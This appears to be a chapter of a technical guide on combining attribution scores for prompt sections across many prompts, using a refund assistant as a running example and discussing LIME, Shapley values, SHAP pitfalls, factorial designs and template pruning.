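The signed mean predicts the effect on the batch as a whole. If these are leave-one-out attributions, deleting B from every prompt would change each output's score by 0.5 but leave the average unchanged, because the rises and falls cancel. The refund assistant's customer profile has this kind of effect when the output score is the probability of the correct decision.

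To keep this cancellation visible, the engineer can average the positive and negative attributions separately, counting all the others as zero. B then has 0.25 in each direction, while A has 0.10 and 0. The difference between these averages is the signed mean, and their sum is the mean absolute value. The next step for a section like B is to find out what distinguishes the prompts with positive attributions from those with negative ones.

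The mean absolute value is by far the largest for B, which is right if the engineer wants to know what can change a decision. But it barely distinguishes A, which has a small effect on every prompt, from C, which has an enormous effect on one. Random error also makes it positive for a section with no effect.

The share of prompts above a threshold separates A from C, provided the threshold is well above the noise. If random error has a standard deviation of 0.1, an irrelevant section will exceed a threshold of 0.1 on about 32% of prompts, but one of 0.3 on only 0.3%. However, the share is zero for A, even though A has a real effect that is the same on every prompt.

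Frequency in the top *k* doesn't require attributions to be on the same scale in every prompt. Its weakness is that some section always ranks first, however small its effect. A is in the top two on nine prompts only because C has no effect on those nine. If none of the shop's five sections had any effect, random error would still put each in the top three on about 60% of prompts.

*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) compared statistics like these on a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain had the third-highest mean absolute attribution, 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a mean of 0.43 but were in the top three for 34%. Capital loss was eighth by mean absolute value but second by range (the highest attribution minus the lowest), because a few people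 had extreme losses. The researchers suggest using the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles to find features that matter in more than a handful of cases. If C's attribution of 0.9 occurred on one prompt in a hundred, its range would still be 0.9 but this distance would be 0.

They also interviewed ten developers, all of whom used rankings by mean absolute value in their work. Seven later saw four rankings of the same features side by side. Five treated disagreements between the rankings as leads to investigate, and one participant found patients with impossibly low blood pressure readings, which were probably missing or mistyped values. The participants also became less certain about what the model had learned, and they worried about the extra time. The extra time matters less for a prompt with five or eight sections than for a model with hundreds of features. For the shop, it seems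 reasonable to report the positive and negative means and the share above a threshold every time, and to look at individual prompts when these measures disagree.

### Statistics designed for words

Many published statistics come from research on classifying documents, where the features are words and most words appear in only a few documents. The square root in the table is the formula that Ribeiro and colleagues used in LIME:

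importance of *i* = √(Σₙ |*a*ᵢₙ|),

where *a*ᵢₙ is the attribution of feature *i* in document *n*. Taking the root never changes the ranking. It matters only when LIME adds up the importance of all the words that a set of explanations covers, where it stops one very common word from outweighing many others. If every section appears in every prompt, the ranking is the same as by mean absolute value.

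Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, point out that this formula assumes that more frequent features have a larger effect. They tested it on a sentiment classifier for reviews and a topic classifier for newsgroup messages. They removed words from each document in order of overall importance and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Removing words in LIME's order lowered the probability only slightly more than removing them at random, and the first few words removed had no more effect than random ones.

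The first alternative divides the sum of a word's absolute attributions by the number of documents where its attribution isn't zero. This worked much better in the removal tests, but it assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. It also transfers poorly to prompt sections, because attributions from reruns are almost never exactly zero. In the ten-prompt example, it gives A 0.10, B 0.50 and C 0.90, so C ranks first. If C's nine zeros were 0.01 instead, its importance would fall to about 0.10.

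The second alternative favors words whose attributions belong mostly to one class. For each word, it works as follows:

1. Compute LIME's root within each class *c*, then divide by the total over classes to get a share *p*_c.
2. Compute the entropy *H* = −Σ *p*_c log *p*_c, which is zero if one class has everything and highest if the classes share equally.
3. Multiply the word's overall LIME importance by 1 − (*H* − *H*_min) / (*H*_max − *H*_min), where *H*_min and *H*_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any word.

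This method did best on the newsgroup messages, which had twenty classes, while the average did slightly better on the two-class reviews. The method can miss a section that matters mainly in failures if failures are rare. For example, the engineer could treat the shop's 880 correct decisions and 120 wrong refusals as the two classes. The customer profile's mean attribution is eight times as high among the wrong refusals, but there are so few of them that the sums are almost equal (880 × 0.05 = 44 and 120 × 0.40 = 48, if all the attributions are positive). The profile therefore has the highest entropy of the five sections, which gives it an importance of exactly zero. If the engineer divides each sum by the number of prompts in its group before taking the root, the profile has the lowest entropy instead. Any class-specific statistic needs this correction when the groups differ in size.

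Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2019), in *NormLime*, multiply each absolute attribution by its share of the total for that explanation:

importance of *i* = average of |*a*ᵢₙ| × (|*a*ᵢₙ| / Σⱼ |*a*ⱼₙ|),

where the average covers only explanations in which feature *i* has a nonzero attribution. In the example, A gets 0.016, B gets 0.39 and C gets 0.54, so a section that mattered on one prompt in ten comes first. The class-specific version computes the same average separately for each predicted class.

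In a survey, 83 people chose which of four pictures best showed what distinguishes one handwritten digit from the others. NormLIME's pictures received 939 votes, against 438 for LIME's and 283 for two gradient methods together. The vote measured how convincing the pictures looked. Ahern and colleagues describe LIME's importance as the square root of summed *squares*, which isn't the formula in the LIME paper, so they may not have tested the published method. In the ten-prompt example, squaring moves C ahead of A.

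### Counting anchors

Some methods label features instead of scoring them. A word is an anchor if keeping it while changing other words in the document leaves the prediction the same with high probability. This tests whether the word is enough for the prediction, whereas leave-one-out tests whether the prediction depends on it. In the refund case, the engineer could keep a customer's profile, vary the other sections, and call the profile an anchor if the assistant still refused in at least 95% of runs.

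To combine anchors over many documents, Mor and colleagues assume that some of the labels are mistakes. Their formula compares how often a word is an anchor with how often it appears as an ordinary word:

importance = (1/α) × (word's share of all anchors) − (1/α − 1) × (word's share of all non-anchors).

α is the assumed probability that an anchor label is right. With α = 0.5, the value used in the paper, a word's importance is twice its share of anchors, minus its share of non-anchors. Common words lose most of their importance because they make up a large share of the non-anchors. For a classifier that detects fake toy reviews, ranking words by the square root of their anchor count put "it", "the" and "to" among the ten most important words for one class. Ranking them by the fraction of their occurrences that were anchors put "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths" there instead. The new formula's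 top ten included "broke", "disappointment" and "waste", but still included "not", "but" and "it".

Mor and colleagues then added short sentences containing highly ranked words to documents of the opposite class. Adding "It is just a small item" lowered the classifier's accuracy by 60%, but replacing "small" with "usual" reduced the drop to 8%. Across eight such pairs, the drops were 32% to 62% with the highly ranked word and at most 8% with its replacement. They chose the sentences and replacements by hand, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that the classifier relied on these words. In their removal tests, LIME's root performed about as well as the new formula.

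For sections that occur once in every prompt, the root, the fraction and the new formula all give the same ranking, so the fraction is enough. The formula is useful for optional sections or for words within the customer's message. Anchors also need a baseline, because if the assistant refuses 96% of requests whatever they contain, every section passes a 95% threshold without having any influence.

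### Why Shapley values can be averaged

The signed mean has a mathematical justification that the other statistics lack. Let *f*ₙ(*R*) be the output score of prompt *n* with only the set of sections *R* present, and let *F*(*R*) be the average of that score over all *N* prompts. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of differences between scores, with the same weights for every prompt. The order of averaging and summing therefore doesn't matter:

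(1/*N*) Σₙ φᵢ(*f*ₙ) = (1/*N*) Σₙ Σ_R weight(*R*) × [*f*ₙ(*R* and *i*) − *f*ₙ(*R*)]

= Σ_R weight(*R*) × [*F*(*R* and *i*) − *F*(*R*)] = φᵢ(*F*).

The mean of a section's Shapley values over many prompts is its Shapley value for the mean score. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, use this property in SAGE, a method that measures how much each feature contributes to a model's accuracy over a whole dataset. Suppose the shop's assistant decides correctly in 88% of runs with the whole prompt and in 50% with every section removed or replaced. The sections' mean Shapley values for the probability of a correct decision then add up to 0.38, and the engineer can say how much of the assistant's accuracy each section accounts for.

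The equation assumes that the sections match across prompts, and it is exact when both sides use the same stored results. If each side uses new runs, the two sides will differ slightly because of the randomness that Naudot and colleagues describe.

The equation can also save a lot of computation when an engineer needs only the signed mean, because they don't need an accurate Shapley value for any single prompt. For each prompt, they can start with none of the eight sections, add them one at a time in a random order, and record the change at each step. That takes nine calls per prompt, or 9,000 for the batch, which is as many as leave-one-out and far fewer than the 256,000 for exact values. If a section's recorded changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, the standard error of its mean is about 0.016. Covert and colleagues sample in a similar way and stop when the largest standard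 error is a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest values. The attributions this method gives for individual prompts are far too noisy to use for absolute values, top-*k* counts or studying single failures.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, used average scores to compute exact Shapley values for five optional parts of an AI agent: planning instructions, tools, memory, a reasoning format and a prompt to reflect on each step. Liu ran all 32 combinations of these parts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks.

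| Part | HotpotQA (finding facts) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Reasoning format | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Pooling the two sets of questions would give memory a mean of −0.0005, so it would seem to have no effect. Memory may help with one kind of question and hurt with the other, though its value on HotpotQA was too small to distinguish from zero. Pooling would also mix two scales, because HotpotQA gives partial credit for overlapping words and GSM8K counts only exact answers.

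To decide whether to delete a section, the engineer should test the shortened prompt, because high mean Shapley values don't show which sections to keep. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, treats the choice of features as a separate decision and cites counterexamples in which Shapley values are a poor guide to it. Liu's results include a likely example. Reflection had a slightly positive value on HotpotQA, but adding it to an agent that had only tools lowered the average score from 0.233 to 0.193 over ten repeats. The Shapley value averages over all combinations of parts, including many that nobody would use.

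### Where the equation fails

Leave-one-out attributions can be averaged in the same way as Shapley values because they are also differences between scores. Weights from an ordinary regression can also be averaged this way if every prompt uses the same masks. If each prompt uses new random masks, the equation holds approximately for these weights. The equation no longer holds after any of three common steps.

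Section B's mean attribution of 0 correctly describes its effect on the average score. Its mean absolute attribution of 0.50 is useful because it measures the average size of B's attributions regardless of sign, but it isn't B's effect on any average. Absolute attributions, summed over sections, also no longer equal the total change in the score.

Normalizing a prompt's attributions by dividing them by their total gives that prompt a weight of one over the total. The combined attributions then describe a weighted average score in which the prompts with the smallest effects count the most.

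**Sparse regressions.** In the simplest case, LASSO moves every weight toward zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. If that amount is 0.15, section C's single attribution of 0.9 becomes 0.75, and its mean over ten prompts is 0.075. Applying LASSO to the average score instead would reduce C's 0.09 to zero. LIME also limits the number of features in each explanation, to ten in some of Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments and six in another. Under a limit of six, a feature that ranked seventh in all 1,000 explanations would get a mean of zero.

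### When a mean of zero is misleading

An engineer might expect a mean absolute value of zero to be safe evidence that the model ignores a section, since nothing can cancel between prompts. But effects can also cancel inside a single Shapley value. Suppose the probability of a refusal is 0.5 with neither the profile nor the message, 0.8 with the profile alone, 0.9 with the message alone, and 0.6 with both. The profile's Shapley value is

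½ × (0.8 − 0.5) + ½ × (0.6 − 0.9) = 0.

If every prompt were like this, the profile's mean absolute Shapley value would be zero, even though deleting the profile would raise every customer's chance of a refusal by 0.3. The positive term that cancels this effect comes from a prompt with a profile but no message, which the assistant never receives in practice.

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that the same thing can happen with SHAP, which replaces missing features with values from other rows of the data. Its example is a function of two features, with data points on a ring. The first feature's SHAP value is zero at every data point, even though the function depends on that feature. SHAP evaluates the function at combinations of values that never occur in the data, and the function's behavior there can hide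 the dependence.

The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the attributions, so that the dataset also includes unusual combinations. A small mean absolute SHAP value on the shuffled data then provably means that the feature has little effect and is safe to discard. The proof also covers KernelSHAP, the most common way to approximate SHAP values.

The shop could apply this by shuffling profiles and messages among its prompts, then filling each missing section with one from another prompt. The guarantee covers only this kind of replacement, not deletion. Like any swap between prompts, this can't measure the effect of the policy text. The ring example came from a search for a function with this property, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur by accident. For deletions, computing leave-one-out attributions too is a safeguard that takes little extra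 computation. In the refund example, they would be −0.3 on every prompt.

### When the mix of prompts changes

A batch mean depends on both the prompts in the batch and how the model processes them. Suppose the shop replaces version 1 of its assistant with version 2, and the engineer wants to know whether the worked examples now have more influence. Around the same time, a new web form encourages customers to write longer messages.

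| | Version 1: share of requests | Version 1: mean attribution | Version 2: share of requests | Version 2: mean attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 90% | 0.30 | 10% | 0.35 |
| Long requests | 10% | 0.05 | 90% | 0.10 |
| All requests | | 0.275 | | 0.125 |

The overall mean has fallen by more than half, even though the examples have more influence in version 2 on both short and long requests. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox. The new mix of requests lowered the mean by 0.20 and the change in the assistant's behavior raised it by 0.05, for a net fall of 0.15.

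The best remedy is to run both versions on the same prompts, which removes the effect of the mix even if the engineer doesn't know which characteristic of the requests has changed. If the old version is no longer available, the engineer can report each group separately or weight the groups to give both versions the same mix. With version 1's mix, version 2 has a mean of 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.325, compared with 0.275. Grouping by length works only if length is what matters. A shift in products or languages could cause the same reversal and would need its own grouping.

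If the edit replaces a section with one from another prompt, the pool of replacements should stay the same too. SHAP fills in missing features with values from the whole dataset, so a change elsewhere in the data can alter the attributions of cases that haven't changed, as *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) points out.

The same problem can affect a comparison between failures and successes. If the profile had more influence on long requests, and most wrong refusals were responses to long requests, its mean attribution would be higher among the wrong refusals even if it had nothing to do with the mistakes. The engineer can check for this by comparing wrong refusals with correct decisions on requests of similar length.

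A mean can also describe individual prompts poorly. Version 1's mean of 0.275 is far too high for long requests. Okeson and colleagues warn that drawing conclusions about individuals from a summary can hide harmful behavior toward a particular group, such as older patients when the model is used in medicine. A small group could have a very high attribution for a section without changing the overall mean much.

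### Normalization and prompts where nothing mattered

There are reasons to normalize. Van der Linden and colleagues note that the size of an attribution depends partly on how many features share the explanation and on the prediction's probability, so equal attributions in two documents may not mean equal importance. Dividing by the total of the absolute attributions puts every prompt on the same scale. Unfortunately, it does this even to prompts where no section had any real effect:

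| | Section D | Section E | D's share | E's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 80% | 20% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 25% | 75% |
| Mean | 0.205 | 0.065 | 52.5% | 47.5% |

The attributions for prompt 2 are small enough to be random error, but after normalization they count as much as those for prompt 1, so D's lead almost disappears. In a large batch with many such prompts, every section's share approaches the same value.

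If the output score is a probability and the sections match, the attributions are already on a common scale and don't need normalizing. If normalization is necessary, for example because the prompts have very different numbers of sections, the engineer can first set aside prompts whose total attribution is no larger than the noise. They should report how many they set aside, because readers will want to know if, say, a third of the decisions hardly depend on any one section. NormLIME's formula is a compromise that multiplies the share by the attribution itself, so a prompt with tiny attributions adds very little.

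### Long sections

If a tool gives each token its own attribution, adding up the absolute values favors long sections. If each token has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.005, the average absolute error is about 0.004. Errors alone would then give a 400-token policy a total of 1.6 and a ten-token line in the profile a total of 0.04.

Adding the signed attributions before taking the absolute value reduces the problem. If the errors are independent, the random part of the policy's total is then typically about 0.1 (0.005 × √400). Averaging over the tokens instead would understate the effect of a long policy with one decisive clause.

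Deleting or replacing each section as a whole avoids both problems, though removing a long customer message is still a bigger edit than removing a short one. Plotting the message's attribution against its length shows whether the mean attribution mostly reflects length. If it does, the engineer should report separate means for short and long messages.

### Position and content

Because the shop's template always puts the refund policy second, a high attribution for the policy could be due to its text or its place in the prompt. More prompts from the same template can't separate the two.

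In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two small language models to classify random sequences of twenty symbols or words with random labels, so neither the position nor the identity of a token carried any information. They then used six attribution methods, including LIME and a form of SHAP, to find the token with the highest attribution in each of 1,000 new sequences. Without bias, each position would have the highest attribution about 5% of the time, but the results showed patterns that chance couldn't explain. For example, with one of the models, a simple gradient method strongly favored the first position. A more elaborate gradient method was more even across positions but favored periods over commas.

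Different attribution methods gave different patterns for the same model, so part of the bias came from the methods. The methods whose results differed most from the others also tended to be the most biased. The rest of the bias may come from the models, which can become more sensitive to some positions even when trained on random labels. Both models were small classifiers, so the size of the bias probably doesn't carry over to a modern assistant.

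An effect of position is more likely to be real when it is measured with reruns. If deleting the second section changes the decision, the decision does depend on having that text in that place. But the engineer can't conclude that the *content* of the policy explains the whole change, because deleting a section also moves everything after it closer to the start, which could change the output by itself.

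Kamp and colleagues compared their results with an even spread over positions. That baseline suits random sequences but not the shop's prompts, where a policy should matter more than a role statement wherever it appears. The engineer can instead rerun part of the batch with the sections in random order, rewording phrases such as "the policy below" where necessary, and tabulate the mean attribution by section and position. If the policy averages 0.45 in second place and 0.25 in fourth, position matters, and the average over all positions is a fairer figure for comparing the policy with other sections. But 0.45 is still the right figure for predicting the effect of deleting the policy from the shop's current template, where it comes second.

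## Measuring section effects with designed sets of prompts

The methods so far start from existing outputs and compute attributions for each one. An engineer can instead vary the sections over a set of prompts and fit one model to all the scores. For each of the shop's 1,000 requests, a program could make a separate 50/50 random choice to include or omit the role statement, the policy, the worked examples and the customer profile. It would always keep the customer's message. The average effect of the profile on refusals is then the refusal rate in the roughly 500 prompts with a profile minus the rate in the rest.

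One call per request is enough to measure all four sections, because every reply counts toward every comparison. The standard error of each effect is at most about 0.03. If the engineer instead divided the requests among the whole prompt and four versions that each omit a different section, each version would get only 200 requests, and the standard error could reach 0.05. But the coin tosses can't be used to attribute the reply to a single request, so they can't explain why the assistant refused the kettle refund.

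### Why the sections have to vary at random

A company can misjudge a section's effect from its existing logs if the section appeared more often with some kinds of request than with others. Suppose staff added a fraud reminder to 80% of the prompts about expensive orders and 20% of those about cheap ones. The assistant refuses 40% of requests about expensive orders and 10% of those about cheap ones, whether or not the reminder is there. With 500 requests of each kind, the refusal rate in the logs is 34% with the reminder and 16% without it, even though the reminder has no effect. If staff had tossed a coin to decide which prompts got the reminder, both rates would be about 25%.

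Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, describe the same problem, in which a prompt looks better than it is because people happened to try it on easier questions. They estimate how much of the score the question itself explains and remove that part, which works only for differences between questions that the data capture. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) makes similar adjustments to records of prompt edits but presents the results as associations rather than causal effects, partly because a single edit often changed several features of a prompt at once.

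If coin tosses decide which sections each prompt includes, the engineer doesn't need to know what else differs between the prompts. Expensive orders, angry customers and anything else that affects refusals are equally likely to appear with or without a given section. In the framework of *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012), each request has a score under every combination of sections, and the random assignment determines which of these scores the engineer sees. *On Randomization-based and Regression-based Inferences for 2^K Factorial Designs* (2016) shows that regression and reasoning from the random assignment lead to equivalent conclusions, so the engineer can analyze the results with ordinary software.

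The causal claim covers only the exact text that the computer included or left out. Yang and colleagues call a question such as "what is the effect of the patient's gender?" ill-defined, because a prompt can convey gender in many ways and each may affect the output differently. Likewise, randomly including one role statement doesn't measure the effect of role statements in general. Measuring that general effect would require choosing at random among several differently worded role statements.

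### 8,192 prompts for one sum

Lauziere and colleagues used a full factorial design, testing every possible combination instead of a random selection. They call their method Interpretable Attribution Models. Each prompt contained one of seven instructions or none, plus any subset of ten worked sums, five right and five wrong, and ended with "3+2=". This gives 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts, which they ran through two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B.

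The score was the probability that the next token was "5", divided by the same probability when the prompt was only "3+2=". A score of 2 therefore means that the added text doubled the chance of the right answer. For each model, they fitted the same kind of straight-line formula as in a surrogate regression, with one coefficient for each of the 17 instructions and worked sums. The intercept is the predicted score for the sum alone. These are some of the coefficients:

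| Text | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 1.604 | 3.324 |
| "Pretend you're a math expert." | +0.045 | −3.057 |
| "Ignore what I say next." | +0.069 | −2.929 |
| "To do addition, subtract the two numbers." | +0.134 | +0.069 |
| Right: "2+3=5" | +0.228 | +0.127 |
| Right: "0+1=1" | −0.033 | +0.538 |
| Wrong: "1+3=2" | −0.450 | −0.745 |
| Wrong: "2+2=3" | −0.586 | −0.144 |
| Wrong: "4+3=5" | −0.093 | −0.085 |

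All five wrong sums lowered the score in both models. The least harmful was "4+3=5", perhaps because it contains the token that the score rewards. The effects of the instructions were much less predictable. Telling GPT-OSS-20B to act as a math expert lowered its score about as much as telling it to ignore what came next, while a plainly false instruction about addition slightly helped both models.

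The formula explained much of the variation in the scores. Its adjusted *R*² (the share of variation explained, adjusted for the number of coefficients) was 0.72 for Mistral-7B and 0.76 for GPT-OSS-20B. The coefficients also correlated with Shapley values at 0.969 and 0.997, which Lauziere and colleagues take as validation. But both calculations average differences between the same 8,192 scores and differ only in their weights. The high correlations therefore show that the choice of weights hardly mattered here, but they can't show that adding up separate effects describes the models' behavior well.

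The formula is badly wrong about the one prompt whose score we know in advance. The sum alone scores exactly 1 by definition, because its probability is divided by itself, yet the fitted intercepts are 1.604 and 3.324. The formula can also predict negative scores, which are impossible for a ratio of probabilities. For GPT-OSS-20B, it gives about −1.29 for the math-expert instruction together with all five wrong sums.

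These errors matter because Lauziere and colleagues express effects as percentages of the intercept. They calculate that "2+2=3" lowers Mistral-7B's score by 36.5% of the baseline, but the same drop is 58.6% of the true baseline of 1. It is safer to read each coefficient as the average change over all 8,192 prompts, which typically contain about five worked sums each.

The *p*-values in the study are also easy to misread. A tiny *p*-value doesn't show that an effect would recur with different wording or a different sum. Lauziere and colleagues ran every prompt in the design once and read the exact probability of "5" from the model, so the scores contain no error from sampling prompts or replies. The regression's "error" is only the gap between the scores and a straight-line formula.

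For a closed model that returns only text, the design also needs repeated runs of each prompt. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) collected eight independent replies from a DeepSeek model for each version of its prompt.

The study's biggest limitation for our purposes is that it tested only one question. "2+2=3" might be harmful before every sum, or only when the answer is close to 3. Testing more combinations of the same worked sums couldn't show which. With the same 8,192 calls, the researchers could have used 256 different sums as questions, with 32 random combinations of worked sums for each. They could then have estimated each effect for every question and seen how much it varied.

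### When sections change each other's effects

Two sections interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. For two sections, the interaction is

score with both − score with the first − score with the second + score with neither.

For the receipt rule that appears in both the policy and the examples, this is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.7. The result is negative because the second copy adds less than it would alone.

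Lauziere and colleagues added interactions between worked sums to their formula, using a procedure that starts with single effects and adds an interaction only if it passes a significance test. Most of the selected interactions between two wrong sums were positive (11 of 14 for Mistral-7B and 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS-20B), so the second wrong sum usually did less harm than it would have done alone. In Mistral-7B, for example, the interaction between "1+0=2" and "2+2=3" was +0.574.

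This could mean that the models give less weight to misinformation once they have seen some, or it could come from measuring effects as differences between scores. Suppose every wrong sum halves the probability of "5". The first lowers the score from 1 to 0.5 and the second from 0.5 to 0.25. The interaction is then 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = +0.25, even though both sums lower the score by the same proportion. With logarithms of the scores, the interaction would be zero, so repeating the analysis with logarithms would show how much of the softening remains.

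The formula also left out interactions between instructions and worked sums. The instruction "Ignore what I say next" probably has such an interaction, since its effect should depend on what comes next.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) used a full factorial design, testing all 27 combinations of three output formats (none, JSON or XML), three personas and three levels of urgency on 164 programming problems with five older OpenAI models. Averaged over all nine combinations of persona and urgency, asking for JSON lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 78.1% to 75.4%. An engineer who tested JSON alone would have expected it to help, because it raised the success rate from 73.8% to 79.3% when the prompt had no added persona or urgency.

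If the separate gains from JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency added up, GPT-4o-mini would have solved 85.4% of the problems with all three. It solved 73.2%, which is 12.2 percentage points less. Across all eight combinations of a format, a persona and some urgency, it did worse than predicted, by 7.6 points on average. The two GPT-4.1 models did slightly better than predicted on average.

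The eight shortfalls are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all depend on the same baseline. Written out, each interaction is

result with all three − result with each one alone + 2 × baseline.

Differences of about three points between conditions could easily arise by chance with 164 problems and one answer to each. If the baseline of 73.8% were three points too low by chance, all eight interactions would be six points too low. Adding the separate gains can also predict scores above a ceiling. For GPT-4o, it predicted scores as high as 94.5%, but no combination exceeded 87.8%.

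For the shop, the most important check is whether the fitted formula correctly predicts the refusal rate for the whole prompt, since customers encounter only that combination. If it doesn't, the engineer should add interactions or use log-odds, and rely on direct comparisons with the whole prompt when deciding what to change.

### Prompts with too many sections for every combination

Fifteen sections have 32,768 combinations. Fractional factorial designs run only a carefully chosen part of them.

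An experimenter can run half of the 32 combinations of five sections by giving each section the value +1 if it is present and −1 if it is missing, then running only the 16 combinations in which the five values multiply to +1. These include the whole prompt, and each section is present in eight of them.

Using only these 16 combinations makes some effects impossible to separate, which statisticians call aliasing. The value for the role statement always equals the product of the other four values, so the estimated effect of the role statement also includes any interaction among all four of the other sections. Likewise, the interaction between any two sections is mixed with the interaction among the other three. The design is still reasonable if interactions among three or more sections are small.

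Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used this design to test five changes to the training of a small language model, and trained each of the 16 versions twice. Sengupta first estimated the noise from the spread of the effects, assuming that most were close to zero. This estimate was about six times as large as the one later calculated from the repeats, and it made several real effects look like noise. Repeats don't remove aliasing, however, because they reuse the same combinations of sections, and only new combinations can remove it.

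Designs that test a smaller fraction of the possible combinations mix up simpler effects. *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* (Chang and Li, 2026) discusses designs for an early search through many candidates, including one that tests seven factors in eight combinations. When the factors are prompt sections, this design mixes each section's effect with interactions between pairs of other sections. This is risky because two sections of a prompt often state the same rule, so they may interact. The results can help choose what to test next, but they aren't enough to justify deleting a section.

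Some experiments also limit how many sections a prompt can contain. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) tested fifteen common additions to prompts, such as "Think through this step by step", with exactly three in each prompt. It used 21 of the 455 possible combinations, chosen so that every addition appeared about equally often and pairs were spread as evenly as possible. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered the same 200 arithmetic problems with each combination.

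They compared nine ways of choosing the 21 combinations. For each, they built one prompt from the three additions that seemed most helpful and another from the three that seemed most harmful, and tested both on new problems. In eight of the nine cases, the "harmful" prompt lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points. Two of the worst additions were instructions to set up equations and to organize the information in a table. The best "helpful" prompt raised accuracy by only 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The model already solved about 83% of the problems without any additions, so it had less room to improve than to get worse.

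Randomly chosen combinations did about as well on the new problems as the specially designed ones, although they gave much less precise estimates of some effects. The experiment also couldn't be used to study interactions. Twenty-one prompts with three additions each contain at most 63 different pairs, so at least 42 of the 105 possible pairs never appeared.

To diagnose a long prompt already in use, it seems better to reverse this design and remove three of the fifteen sections at a time. Each test prompt then keeps twelve sections and stays fairly close to the real one. This would also reveal some rules that the prompt states two or three times, which can't be found by removing one section at a time.

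### Pruning a template

Companies often want to know which sections of a prompt they can delete. *ProCut* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from LinkedIn that scores each segment of a template by its effect on average task performance over a labeled dataset, then keeps the highest-scoring segments, up to a chosen share, in their original order. The scores can come from Shapley values, leave-one-out, LASSO or other methods. One version has a language model choose which combinations of segments to test and then rank the segments.

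On twelve benchmark tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, the average performance was:

| Method | 25% of segments kept | 50% kept | 75% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProCut with Shapley values | 0.575 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| ProCut with leave-one-out | 0.570 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| Trying every combination | 0.567 | 0.847 | 0.834 |
| Asking a language model to shorten the prompt | 0.064 | 0.579 | 0.743 |
| Random selection | 0.104 | 0.359 | 0.567 |

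The uncompressed templates averaged about 0.82, so removing half of the segments did not lower the average. But each template had very few segments, one of which was the question. Random selection did badly partly because it often deleted the question. The near tie between Shapley values and leave-one-out may not hold for long templates that repeat their rules.

The two prompts from LinkedIn's products are a more realistic test. ProCut removed 73% of the prompt that classifies recruiters' actions, with no loss of accuracy. It shortened the prompt that assesses job candidates from more than 2,200 tokens to about 300, and performance improved slightly. Xu and colleagues estimate savings of $7,000 to $8,000 per million calls.

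The test of the second prompt used 46 labeled examples, too few to show that every deleted rule was useless. Suppose the shop's prompt tells the assistant to pass any message about an injury to a human, and one request in 200 mentions an injury. Even if the assistant handles these requests correctly only because of that line, the line's mean attribution is 0.005, less than the role statement's. There is also a 79% chance that none of 46 requests mentions an injury, and then the line would seem to do nothing. Yet a single mishandled injury could cost the shop far more than it saved on tokens. Chen and colleagues similarly object that prompts tuned for average performance can do worse on difficult edge cases.

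The engineer should therefore write test requests for each rule meant for a rare situation, and score them separately. Setting a standard for claiming that a section has *no* effect also helps, because a test that finds no significant effect may have used too few prompts. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), which randomly varied the attributes of hotels in prompts, accepted such a claim only if the data could rule out an effect of 1.5 percentage points or more in either direction.

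Deleting several weak sections at once is also risky, as with the two copies of the receipt rule. *SRAG* (2026) adds labels such as topics to documents so that a search system can find them more easily. Removing any one kind of label made no significant difference, although all the labels together produced large gains.

### Finding out what a section changes

A section can change a reply in ways that the output score doesn't measure. The worked examples might not change the refusal rate but might make the assistant promise a phone call that the shop never makes. *What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Spotlight, a method for finding such changes. It looks for groups of words that appear together more often in one set of outputs than in another. A person then reads the outputs that contain those words.

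The coin-toss design already provides two suitable sets of replies, about 500 from prompts with the worked examples and about 500 from prompts without them, with the other sections spread evenly between the two. If a pattern such as {call, tomorrow} appeared in only one set, it would lead the engineer to the false promises.

Spotlight found several unexpected changes. When a prompt asked a Llama model for a story about a doctor, 73% of the doctors were women. When the prompt named the doctor Smith, 99% were men, and the pattern {He, he} pointed to the change. In another test, the pattern {You, you, believe} exposed a rare failure in which a prompt describing a persona led the model to answer opinion questions on the reader's behalf instead of its own.

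People often miss such differences without help. In one study, about 50 participants each compared groups of ten short texts. Fewer than 60% noticed that the doctors' gender differed between groups, and only 25% noticed that farms in Kansas and Kenya grew different crops. In the farm texts, 54% reported differences that weren't systematic. Showing participants the relevant word pattern helped more of them notice each difference, especially the one in crops.

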